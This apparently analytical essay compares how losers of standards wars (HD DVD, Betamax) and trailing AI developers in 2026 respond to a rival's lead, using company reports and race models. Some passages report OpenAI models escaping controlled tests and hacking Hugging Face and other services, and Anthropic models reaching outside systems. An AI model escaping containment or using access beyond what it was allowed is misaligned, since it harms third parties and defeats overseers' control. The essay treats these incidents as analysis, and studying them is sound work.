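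Goldman Sachs estimated that quitting would improve Toshiba's profits by ¥40 billion to ¥50 billion a year. If Toshiba could have continued for three more years at a cost of ¥45 billion a year, with a 10% chance of turning the market round, it would have needed a prize of ¥135 billion / 0.10 = ¥1,350 billion, or about $12.5 billion, to break even. Toshiba had other uses for its money. On the day it quit, it announced that it would spend over ¥1,700 billion on two memory-chip factories.

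Doubts about feasibility can't explain Toshiba's exit. About a million people had already bought HD DVD machines, and Toshiba (2008) still called HD DVD the best format for consumers when announcing its exit. Toshiba learned from Warner's decision which format studios and shops would support, but nothing about whether the discs worked.

However, Toshiba might have quit within a year or two even if Warner had continued to support both formats. Blu-ray already accounted for 96% of Japanese sales in the last quarter of 2007, and Sony had sold 10.5 million PlayStation 3 consoles, which also play Blu-ray discs.

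### Joining the winner

Engadget's *Official* (2008) reported that Toshiba had no plans to make Blu-ray products when it abandoned HD DVD. On 10 August 2009, Toshiba announced that it had applied to join the Blu-ray Disc Association and would launch Blu-ray players and laptops that year. BetaNews' *Armistice Day for the format war* (2009) reported that the company gave demand from consumers and shops as a reason. Toshiba had given up its own technology but stayed out of the market for only about 18 months.

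The loser of a standards war can usually change sides more easily than the loser of a drug race. The owner of a standard often wants more manufacturers, since each one makes the standard more attractive to film studios and buyers, whereas the winner of a drug race has little reason to let a rival sell the same molecule. When Blu-ray licensing began in 2003, a manufacturer paid $20,000 for the format, plus $120,000 a year and 10 cents per player for copy protection. A company loses less by abandoning its own technology when it can license the winning one cheaply.

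Sharing a technology openly can make winning a standards war less profitable. JVC, the Japanese company that developed the VHS video cassette, shared the technology so openly that it earned little on its investment, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

### Sony's persistence with Betamax

Sony took much longer to give up on Betamax, the home video format it launched in 1975. JVC's VHS followed a year later and overtook Betamax in 1978. The table shows worldwide production of the two formats, including machines made by Sony's and JVC's partners, based on figures from Cusumano and colleagues.

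| Year | Betamax-format machines | VHS machines | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1981 | 3.0 million | 6.5 million | 32% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 20% |
| 1985 | 3.4 million | 41.0 million | 8% |
| 1988 | 148,000 | 44.8 million | 0.3% |

Betamax lost to VHS even though the two formats were close in cost and performance, and Betamax's picture may have been slightly better. JVC was more willing than Sony to share control and to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names. Sony had refused to do this for Hitachi, which chose VHS. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, also had far more manufacturing capacity. In about two months, Matsushita's engineers doubled the VHS recording time to four hours because the American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a football game.

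Sony's persistence looks more reasonable judged by machines sold than by market share. Its own share of production fell from 28% in 1978 to 9% in 1984, but the market grew so fast that its output rose from about 400,000 machines to 2.7 million.

Network effects were also weak at first. Most early owners used their machines to record television programmes, which required only blank cassettes, and these were easy to buy in either format. In the late 1970s, three quarters of American owners had bought no prerecorded tapes. Film rental grew rapidly in the mid-1980s, and rental shops stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines. In 1984 Zenith, the leading American television brand, switched from Betamax to VHS. A year later Betamax production had fallen by almost half. For HD DVD, network effects mattered from the start, because people bought its players mainly to watch films.

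Sony's exit is hard to date. It began making VHS recorders in 1988, according to Advanced Television's *Sony kills off Betamax*, but kept making Betamax recorders until 2002 and shipping cassettes until March 2016, as TV Technology's *Sony Ends Beta Videotape Production* reported. A researcher who dated its exit by the last product would conclude that Sony stayed in the race for 40 years, although it had accepted defeat in the home market by 1988. By then it had also redirected some of the technology to Betacam, a related format that television news crews used for many years.

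Sony's persistence with Betamax after VHS took the lead may not have been hopeless. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the American market for video recorders and found no point at which VHS's lead became irreversible. But Sony's attempts to recover only temporarily interrupted the trend toward VHS. Cusumano and colleagues think Betamax might have survived as a second format if Sony had kept it distinctive, perhaps for high-quality recording, but JVC and Matsushita usually matched Sony's new features too quickly for Betamax to stay distinctive.

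Apple continued to sell the Macintosh in the 1990s, after most personal computer users had settled on Microsoft's Windows and many software companies wrote for Windows first. In 1997 Microsoft invested $150 million in Apple and promised to keep making Office for the Macintosh for five years. Apple kept the software that many of its customers needed most, whereas Toshiba had lost the support of the largest seller of DVDs. A trailing platform can survive with a small market share if it keeps the most important products that go with it.

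### Why second place is worth more in science

A scientist can easily cite two papers on the same protein, but few households would buy two disc players and two copies of each film. The losing standard can keep more of the market if it is cheap to use both standards or to convert between them. *Winners take some* (2013) gives the example of flash memory cards, where several formats survived because people could use converters. Whether a market for AI models would tip toward one supplier also depends partly on how easily customers can switch between suppliers or use several at once.

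Some companies tried to make HD DVD and Blu-ray coexist. In January 2007 LG Electronics introduced a player for both kinds of disc, and Warner showed a prototype disc that would work in either kind of player. If such products had become cheap and common, Warner's choice of Blu-ray a year later would have mattered much less to buyers, and Toshiba might have kept a profitable minority of the market.

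The difference in what losers keep partly explains why most scooped teams finished while Toshiba quit, but so does the difference in remaining costs. A scooped team with a completed structure had little left to pay for, while Toshiba faced losses of tens of billions of yen a year. Even with 44% of the market, Toshiba might still have quit if it couldn't reduce those losses.

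## What trailing AI developers have done

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were still training their own general-purpose AI models in December 2026, although the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of theirs. The start-ups Inflection AI, Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI gave up trying to build the most capable models between March 2024 and January 2025, and leading founders of the first three joined Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively.

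These companies are a small, hand-picked set, so they can't show what share of trailing AI developers quit. Most are well known, and the set would miss a little-known start-up that quietly stopped training models. AI companies don't have to register their projects the way drug companies must register most trials, so the record depends heavily on press reports and company statements. Those statements are self-serving, because a company has good reason to call a retreat a change of focus if it wants to keep its customers, staff and investors.

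### Amazon's retreat from Nova

Amazon unveiled its Nova models in December 2024. A year later, it announced four more, which it said had "industry-leading price-performance" (Amazon, 2025). But in late July 2026, Business Insider reported that the company was winding down most of the range. The cuts covered the high-end models Premier and Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. Existing customers could keep using them in what some staff called "keep the lights on" mode (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*).

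Amazon had also just cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) group. A spokesperson said the company changed its range of models "based on what customers need", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*. The spokesperson did not mention competitors in the statement, but the same article noted that Nova had never attracted as much interest as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

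Amazon was moving staff and money to Frontier Model Research, a new group building one larger model, although Constantin wrote that the company had "quit a race it never led". Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon through its 2024 deal with the robotics start-up Covariant, led the group.

On 30 July, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon could have a "wildly successful business" without its own frontier model (one of the most capable models available), because no single model would dominate (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). He still wanted one, to have more control over cost, speed and the model's priorities. He expected at least half a dozen models of similar quality within a few years, including one from Amazon, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

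### The release of Ergo

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released its new model, Ergo, with open weights, so anyone can download, modify and run it. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, said that Amazon had started building the "production line" behind Ergo about 11 months earlier (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Work on Ergo's foundations had therefore begun about half a year before the Nova cuts became public in July. Amazon was concentrating its effort on one model rather than leaving the race. A researcher counting abandoned products would record four, even though the company never exited.

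Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on software tasks from its own businesses. It kept the data for these tasks out of Ergo's training, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed on the first attempt. DeepSWE is a public coding test.

| Model | Developer | Amazon's software tasks | Amazon's very long tasks | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
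| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 80.8 | 44.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 78.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | OpenAI | 55.3 | 7.3 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (previous generation) | Anthropic | 40.8 | 5.7 | 60.1 |

Ergo did better than the leaders' previous models but was well behind their current ones, especially on very long tasks. Judging by DeepSWE alone, Amazon would seem to have caught up.

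Amazon chose the private tests, which may favour Ergo over other open models. Ergo beat Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on all three of them, but Kimi did better on eight of the nine public tests. The leaders' advantage over Ergo is more convincing, because Amazon had no similar reason to exaggerate it.

Amazon doesn't need the best model to profit from Ergo. Wood told Axios that there was a gap for a capable open model from a trusted American organisation, since many of the best open models are Chinese. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends to Ergo and $3 per million that Ergo produces. It can also give the model away and earn money from customers who run it on Amazon's cloud. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon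 isn’t done with AI models yet*).

### Amazon's shares in its rivals

Amazon also profits when its rivals succeed. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company, a stake worth about $161 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon had invested about $18 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Amazon keeps a fee when its cloud customers buy Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon has also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in stages.

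If a new Claude model added $10 billion to Anthropic's value and took $10 billion from the value of Amazon's own models, Amazon's shares in Anthropic would gain $1.46 billion, offsetting about a seventh of the loss. Amazon would recover more through fees and cloud sales. If Ergo instead took business from Claude, Amazon would lose some of what it gained.

These investments reduce what Amazon loses by being behind, which makes it easier to stop. They also help pay for another attempt. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on private investments, mostly its Anthropic shares, although paper gains don't provide cash until Amazon sells. Amazon's decision to continue is therefore a poor guide to what a company without such investments would do.

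### Other companies that stayed in the race

Meta has kept spending heavily despite trailing by a wide margin. It introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026. The following month, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The score did not cover Muse Wonder Full, Meta's more capable version. Fortune reported in October that Meta planned capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026.

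Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was the greater risk. A company that thinks this way can continue despite a small chance of success because it expects an enormous prize. But Zuckerberg was defending spending that Meta had already committed to, so the interview is weak evidence of how he made that decision.

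Smaller developers have also continued. In Amazon's comparison, a current open model from France's Mistral completed 39.4% of the private software tasks, and GLM 5.3, from China's Zhipu, completed 44.3%. Moonshot's Kimi did better than both. TechNode reported that V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was in use by December 2026. Open models can attract customers without being the best, because businesses can adapt them and often run them more cheaply. Fried reported that American open models trail the leaders but help some companies spend less on AI.

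Canada's Cohere has long had a narrower aim, specialising in models that businesses can run on their own systems. It raised $500 million in August 2025.

SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and the combined company has continued to develop the Grok models. Musk said he wanted to build data centres in space. A count of companies would show one fewer developer after the deal, even though the number of competing models had not changed.

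A developer's position can also change quickly. Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google started behind OpenAI, caught up and led by some measures, but had fallen behind again by August 2026. If Google had quit when it was first behind, it would not have competed for the lead.

### Apple and Microsoft use other companies' models

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple said it had compared the options and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. Few large companies have admitted so openly that a competitor's model is better. But Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so it can use Gemini to improve its products without building the best model itself.

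Microsoft both buys from the leaders and competes with them. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, it received a 27% stake in OpenAI and 20% of OpenAI's revenue when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It also has access to OpenAI's technology, including its models. In November 2025, Microsoft invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it bought more shares when Anthropic went public.

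Siegler noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon both said they were comfortable with other companies leading. He pointed out that this is easier to say for a company that owns part of the leaders or isn't at the frontier anyway. Both companies still had teams that seemed to be trying to build frontier models. By November 2026, Microsoft was also competing by offering businesses cheaper and faster models.

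Until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI restricted Microsoft from independently pursuing AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Microsoft expanded its own research after new terms removed that restriction. Its late start is therefore not good evidence that its rivals' success discouraged it.

### Four start-ups that stopped

| Start-up | What happened | Reason the company gave | What became of it |
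|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI (US) | March 2024: Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and licensed the models | A new focus on selling AI to businesses | Its new chief executive said in late 2024 that it no longer competed to build the next generation of models |
| Adept (US) | June 2024: Amazon hired the founders and much of the team, and licensed the technology | Raising money to train models would have distracted it from its product | The team formed the core of Amazon's AGI Lab, which later closed |
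| Character.AI (US) | August 2024: Google hired both founders and licensed the technology | More good models were available from other developers | It kept its chatbot service and turned to other developers' open models |
| 01.AI (China) | January 2025: it stopped training very large models, and part of its team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba | Only large technology companies could afford to continue | By March 2025 it was helping businesses use DeepSeek's models |

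None of the four developers simply shut down. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were nearly absorbed. In each case, a larger company hired the start-up's leaders and acquired rights to its technology, but the start-up continued to exist. 01.AI narrowed its work and then built its business on a competitor's model.

The cost of training seems to have mattered at least as much as any single rival success. Adept and 01.AI both said so, in different ways. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023. Less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal, it released a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 using 40% of the computing power for training. If that was accurate, Inflection's technology was still competitive, but the company would have needed far more money to keep up with the next generation of models.

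Stopping could also pay well. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, and Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal. A founder might accept such an offer even if the start-up had a reasonable chance of catching up. As with acquired drug projects, a deal alone doesn't show that the start-up's work was failing.

After competitors released good open models, Character.AI and 01.AI could switch to those models and offer a chatbot or business software without training a large model themselves. Toshiba made a similar move when it began selling Blu-ray players after giving up HD DVD.

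Adept left the race in two steps. Its team first continued the work inside Amazon and produced Nova Act, a service for building AI agents that use a web browser. Amazon was still promoting Nova Act in December 2025. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* reports that Amazon closed the AGI Lab in 2026, before winding down the Nova models. A study that ended in 2025 would have counted Adept's researchers as still in the race.

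### OpenAI's pauses for safety

A developer can also stop training for reasons unrelated to a competitor's lead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level it classifies as critical in its safety rules.

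On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to make its test environments more secure and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training and work on products continued.

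OpenAI, one of the leaders at the time, did not stay out of the race. On 8 September its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, promoted GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused training again later that month because AI agents had escaped from another supposedly secure environment. The security improvements made after the first incident had not prevented the second.

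OpenAI itself gave the safety explanation, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) noted that Hugging Face's chief executive had also spoken publicly about the July attack. Siegler listed more cynical explanations for the leading developers' caution. They might want to keep competitors out or cut spending before going public, or they might be short of computing power. Even if one of these were true, OpenAI would not have been quitting because a rival was ahead.

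A count of stopped training runs would not distinguish OpenAI's pauses from retreats like 01.AI's. A trailing developer might also present a retreat as a safety measure, so it matters whether the company was already behind when it stopped and whether it later resumed training.

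## Does the evidence from drugs carry over to AI?

Most trailing AI developers have carried on in some form, but no rival has yet held a lead that looked permanent. The argument that such a leader would drive the others out has four premises:

1. The leader takes most of the prize.
2. The others can tell that they have lost.
3. The leader's success does little to improve the others' own chances.
4. The others must live on what their projects earn.

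Johnson & Johnson gave up on new hepatitis C drugs in conditions close to these. Competitors' cures were shrinking the market, published sales figures showed this, and its own treatment already worked so well that a rival's success could hardly raise its chances of success. All three conditions are less clear in AI.

### How much of the prize the leader would take

Customers can use several AI models at once, so the market need not settle on one supplier the way the market for high-definition discs did. Leads are also short. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage without continuing to improve its models.

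*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a head start improves a developer's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Each developer also has a business that keeps its value whoever wins. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times as much as each business. If those values are 300 and 100, a developer's expected total is 200 when all three are level and about 167 when it is a year behind the leader.

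A loss of a sixth would rarely persuade a company to quit. But Gan set the value of a head start so that the model would match an assumed speed of research, rather than estimating it from sales. If a head start were worth twice as much, the trailing developer could expect only about 137.

A small lead could also grow if AI takes over more of the work of AI research. Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Over that period, the speed of research with the same computing power rises tenfold. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three months.

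A developer three months behind the leader would trail by about 12% of the total progress a year into the period, and by about 50% when the leader finishes. The follower would still finish three months later, unless the leader used those months to shut it out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an extreme version of this to employees in October 2026. In one of his three "endgames" for AI, a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out every rival and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Altman called this outcome obviously bad and said he had included it only for completeness, according to Long Yue of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

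The leader therefore seems unlikely to take most of today's market, but it might take most of a later one. A trailing developer that expects this has less reason to settle for second place. That doesn't necessarily give it more reason to quit, because overtaking the leader would also be worth far more.

### Whether a developer can tell that it has lost

A drug company learns on a particular day that a rival has won approval. AI developers have no such date for a rival's success, and the rankings keep changing. Google started behind, caught up and later fell behind again. Amazon's Ergo looked level with the leaders on one test but far behind on others.

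Developers may also keep their best systems private for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, assumes that rivals see a developer's progress only after a delay. A trailing developer could then be further behind than it thinks and keep spending on a race it would leave if it knew its true position.

Companies can usually tell when they are behind, as Meta could from Muse Wonder's test scores. But to know that it has lost, a company must also know that it can't catch up. In the patent race where the smallest lead makes the follower quit, it quits because it can never overtake the leader. Google's recovery gives other AI developers a reason to think they could still catch up.

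### What followers gain from the leader's success

Most developers of general-purpose AI build large language models in broadly similar ways, so they are same-technology rivals. But few still doubt that the technology works, so they learn less from a new record than cancer drug companies learned from the first PD-1 approvals. They probably gain more from finding out how the leader set it.

Imitation is easier if a given level of performance soon becomes cheap. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a test of PhD-level science on which OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6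 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

Other measures give very different results. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, adjusted for model quality. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates based on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH 500 and AIME 2024.

| Measure | Source | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks | Roodman | Falls 13-fold |
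| Cost of solving MATH 500 problems | Cited in *The Price of Progress* | Falls 24.5-fold |
| Cost of solving AIME 2024 problems | Cited in *The Price of Progress* | Falls 3.2-fold |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality | Zhu | Fall by about half |
| Posted price of the same model | Zhu | Falls by about 10% |
| Buyer's cost per completed task | Zhu | No longer falling |

The cost per task stopped falling because newer models produce much more text while working out an answer. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose answers may have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate of decline by two thirds.

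All these figures measure the cost of running a model, not the cost of building a competing one. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Both models in the science example came from OpenAI.

Staying at the frontier of AI is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

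Falling costs may therefore help a follower stay in the market without helping it catch up. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion for a 20% chance of matching the leader, or $1 billion for an 80% chance of matching the leader's year-old model. To break even, success would have to be worth $50 billion on the first project but only $1.25 billion on the second. Such a company may give up on having the best model and continue to train cheaper ones.

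Gan also considers what would happen if developers published every finding at once. Nobody could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve a developer's chance of winning, and all of them would slow down. Real developers keep much of their research private, which gives the leader a head start for as long as the secret lasts.

### Who pays for the attempt

Amazon and Meta can pay for AI models with money from their other businesses. The start-ups Adept and 01.AI couldn't, and both cited the cost of training when they stopped. Independent developers depend on investors, and their fundraising plans can change. OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026).

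A rich parent company can afford to keep funding a project that loses money, but it may still quit because it has other uses for the money. Large drug companies drop many promising drugs for this reason. A parent company might also quit because it can use a competitor's model to improve its own products, as Apple does with Google's.

Governments could keep some trailing developers going, as they did with COVID-19 vaccine developers. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that wants a domestic supplier for security reasons might support a developer whose models will never repay their cost. The premise that trailing developers must survive on their project's returns is therefore most realistic for independent start-ups without state support.

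### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limits on speed. The accord is a much lower barrier than the FDA's approval process, which can force a late entrant to run another large trial. The table lists this and other differences.

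| | Drug races | AI races | Likely effect on a trailing AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Protect a molecule for years | Protect less of what makes a model good | Easier to imitate the leader |
| Regulation | Each drug needs approval | The 2026 accord relies on audits | Cheaper to enter late, but no clear date on which a rival has won |
| Products | Years of work on one drug | A stream of new models | More chances to catch up, but no end to the spending |
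| Records | Trial registries and dated decisions | No registry of projects | Can leave quietly, so researchers may miss the exit |

Most of these differences make quitting less likely in AI than in a drug race. The most relevant drug evidence is probably on projects that share both a market and a technology with a rival. In Garfinkel and Hammoudeh's study, such projects advanced faster after a competitor received a breakthrough designation, even in crowded markets. But an AI developer that catches up must keep spending to stay competitive, whereas a drug company needs to succeed only once.

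### When developers stop and when they race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did too. Fudenberg and Koh quote them when introducing their model of when two firms would stop developing a technology that might destroy both.

Each firm advances at the same speed until it stops for good, then keeps selling what it has built. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and ends when both firms have stopped. A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profit exceeds the risk of disaster over the same period.

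Competition pushes both firms to accept more risk. If the firms can see each other stop, the leading technology will go at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would take it if it assumed its rival was about to stop. For one set of illustrative values, the technology reaches a level of 1.0 if the firms always split the market evenly, and between 1.9 and 3.5 if a one-unit lead brings 73% of the market.

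When a lead brings an even larger share of the market, one firm may stop early while the other continues. This is the model's closest equivalent to conceding the race, but the firm that stops remains in business with its existing technology. Both firms are also level until one stops, so the model doesn't show what a firm that is already behind would do.

If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because whichever stopped first would lose ground before the other noticed. The same thing happens if each firm doubts that the other would ever stop. Faster information can make matters worse, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. A trailing developer could therefore stay in a race it doesn't expect to win because it thinks its own exit would not slow anyone else down.

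The developers in Gan's model also share the risk of catastrophe, but they choose how fast to go and can't quit. The model's main scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the risks below are assumed or derived from assumptions, not measured.

| Developers | Computing power used to make models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
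| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With more competitors, each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the risk it adds. If one of three developers quit, the other two would take almost ten months longer. If one slowed down instead, the others would also slow down, but by less.

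Gan's model seems to conflict with the evidence that drug companies in crowded markets slow down after a rival's success. But the developers in the model start in equal positions and can't leave the race, which rules out most of the discouragement effect. The model is more useful for estimating the effects of a developer leaving than for predicting whether one would leave.

### Falling behind and unsafe choices

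A trailing developer that stays in the race may take more risks to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

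The experiment did not support the researchers' original hypotheses. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents, with the odds of an unsafe choice almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Position in the race had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048) and a fifth in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result was statistically significant. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, being ahead did not reduce the odds of another unsafe choice.

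The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The result agrees with the patent-race theory in which followers choose riskier research, but nobody in the experiment could quit. The experiment can't show whether real developers that fall behind would cut back on safety, leave the race or do neither.

### If a rival has an accident

In Krieger's data, companies became about twice as likely to abandon a project after another company's drug with the same market and mechanism failed. An accident at one AI developer would also be bad news about a shared technology. But while a failed trial suggests that other drugs may not work, an AI accident can be evidence that the technology does work. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked other companies in July 2026, the incident showed that the models were capable as well as dangerous.

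Rivals would therefore have little reason to think their own models would be less useful, though they might expect to spend more on security or face new laws. The incidents of 2026 seem to have made developers more careful without driving out any of the largest ones. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models had reached outside systems, it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked. Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped competitors would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

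A much larger accident could have a different effect. Herbst describes an Axios report that executives at leading AI companies were privately planning for a political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water.

New laws could then discourage trailing developers more than the accident itself would. Long reports that Anthropic had already sent members of Congress a draft bill. It would let the US Commerce Department halt the training or use of models that might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and would require at least two independent safety assessments a year. Critics including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said such rules would burden newer developers too heavily.

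An accident at the leading company could lead to stricter rules, which would raise the cost of staying in the race, as the FDA's demand for new trials did for late PD-1 drugs. A leader with large sales could absorb the extra cost more easily than its followers, so the accident could drive them out even if they had done nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A developer might also leave the race on principle. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that developers might race to build AGI without taking enough time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if another suitable project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

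The other project had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether a project meets these conditions, so OpenAI could keep competing if it concluded that the other project was not careful enough or that AGI was more than two years away.

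A drug company abandons a project when it no longer expects to earn enough from it, whereas OpenAI promised to stop even if it could still win. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this promise as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, set out five principles for the company but did not repeat the promise or mention the charter. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say that OpenAI would stop competing. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the five principles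 guided its work. But the charter, including the promise, stayed on OpenAI's website after April.

The new principles also commit OpenAI to resisting the concentration of power. Helping a single project build AGI first could concentrate power instead, which may be one reason Altman left the promise out.

OpenAI's more recent proposals would have developers slow down together. In October 2026 Altman told employees that he favoured an international agency to enforce safety standards, one of three endgames he described. Another would combine the leading laboratories, but he said that OpenAI couldn't give ground to competitors for now, according to Long. The following month, he and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree to limit how capable their models could become, with safeguards required before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than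 people AI can get*.

Competition law could be an obstacle to any such agreement. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would require an exemption from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. An agreement by OpenAI to stop competing with another developer and help it instead could face a similar challenge.
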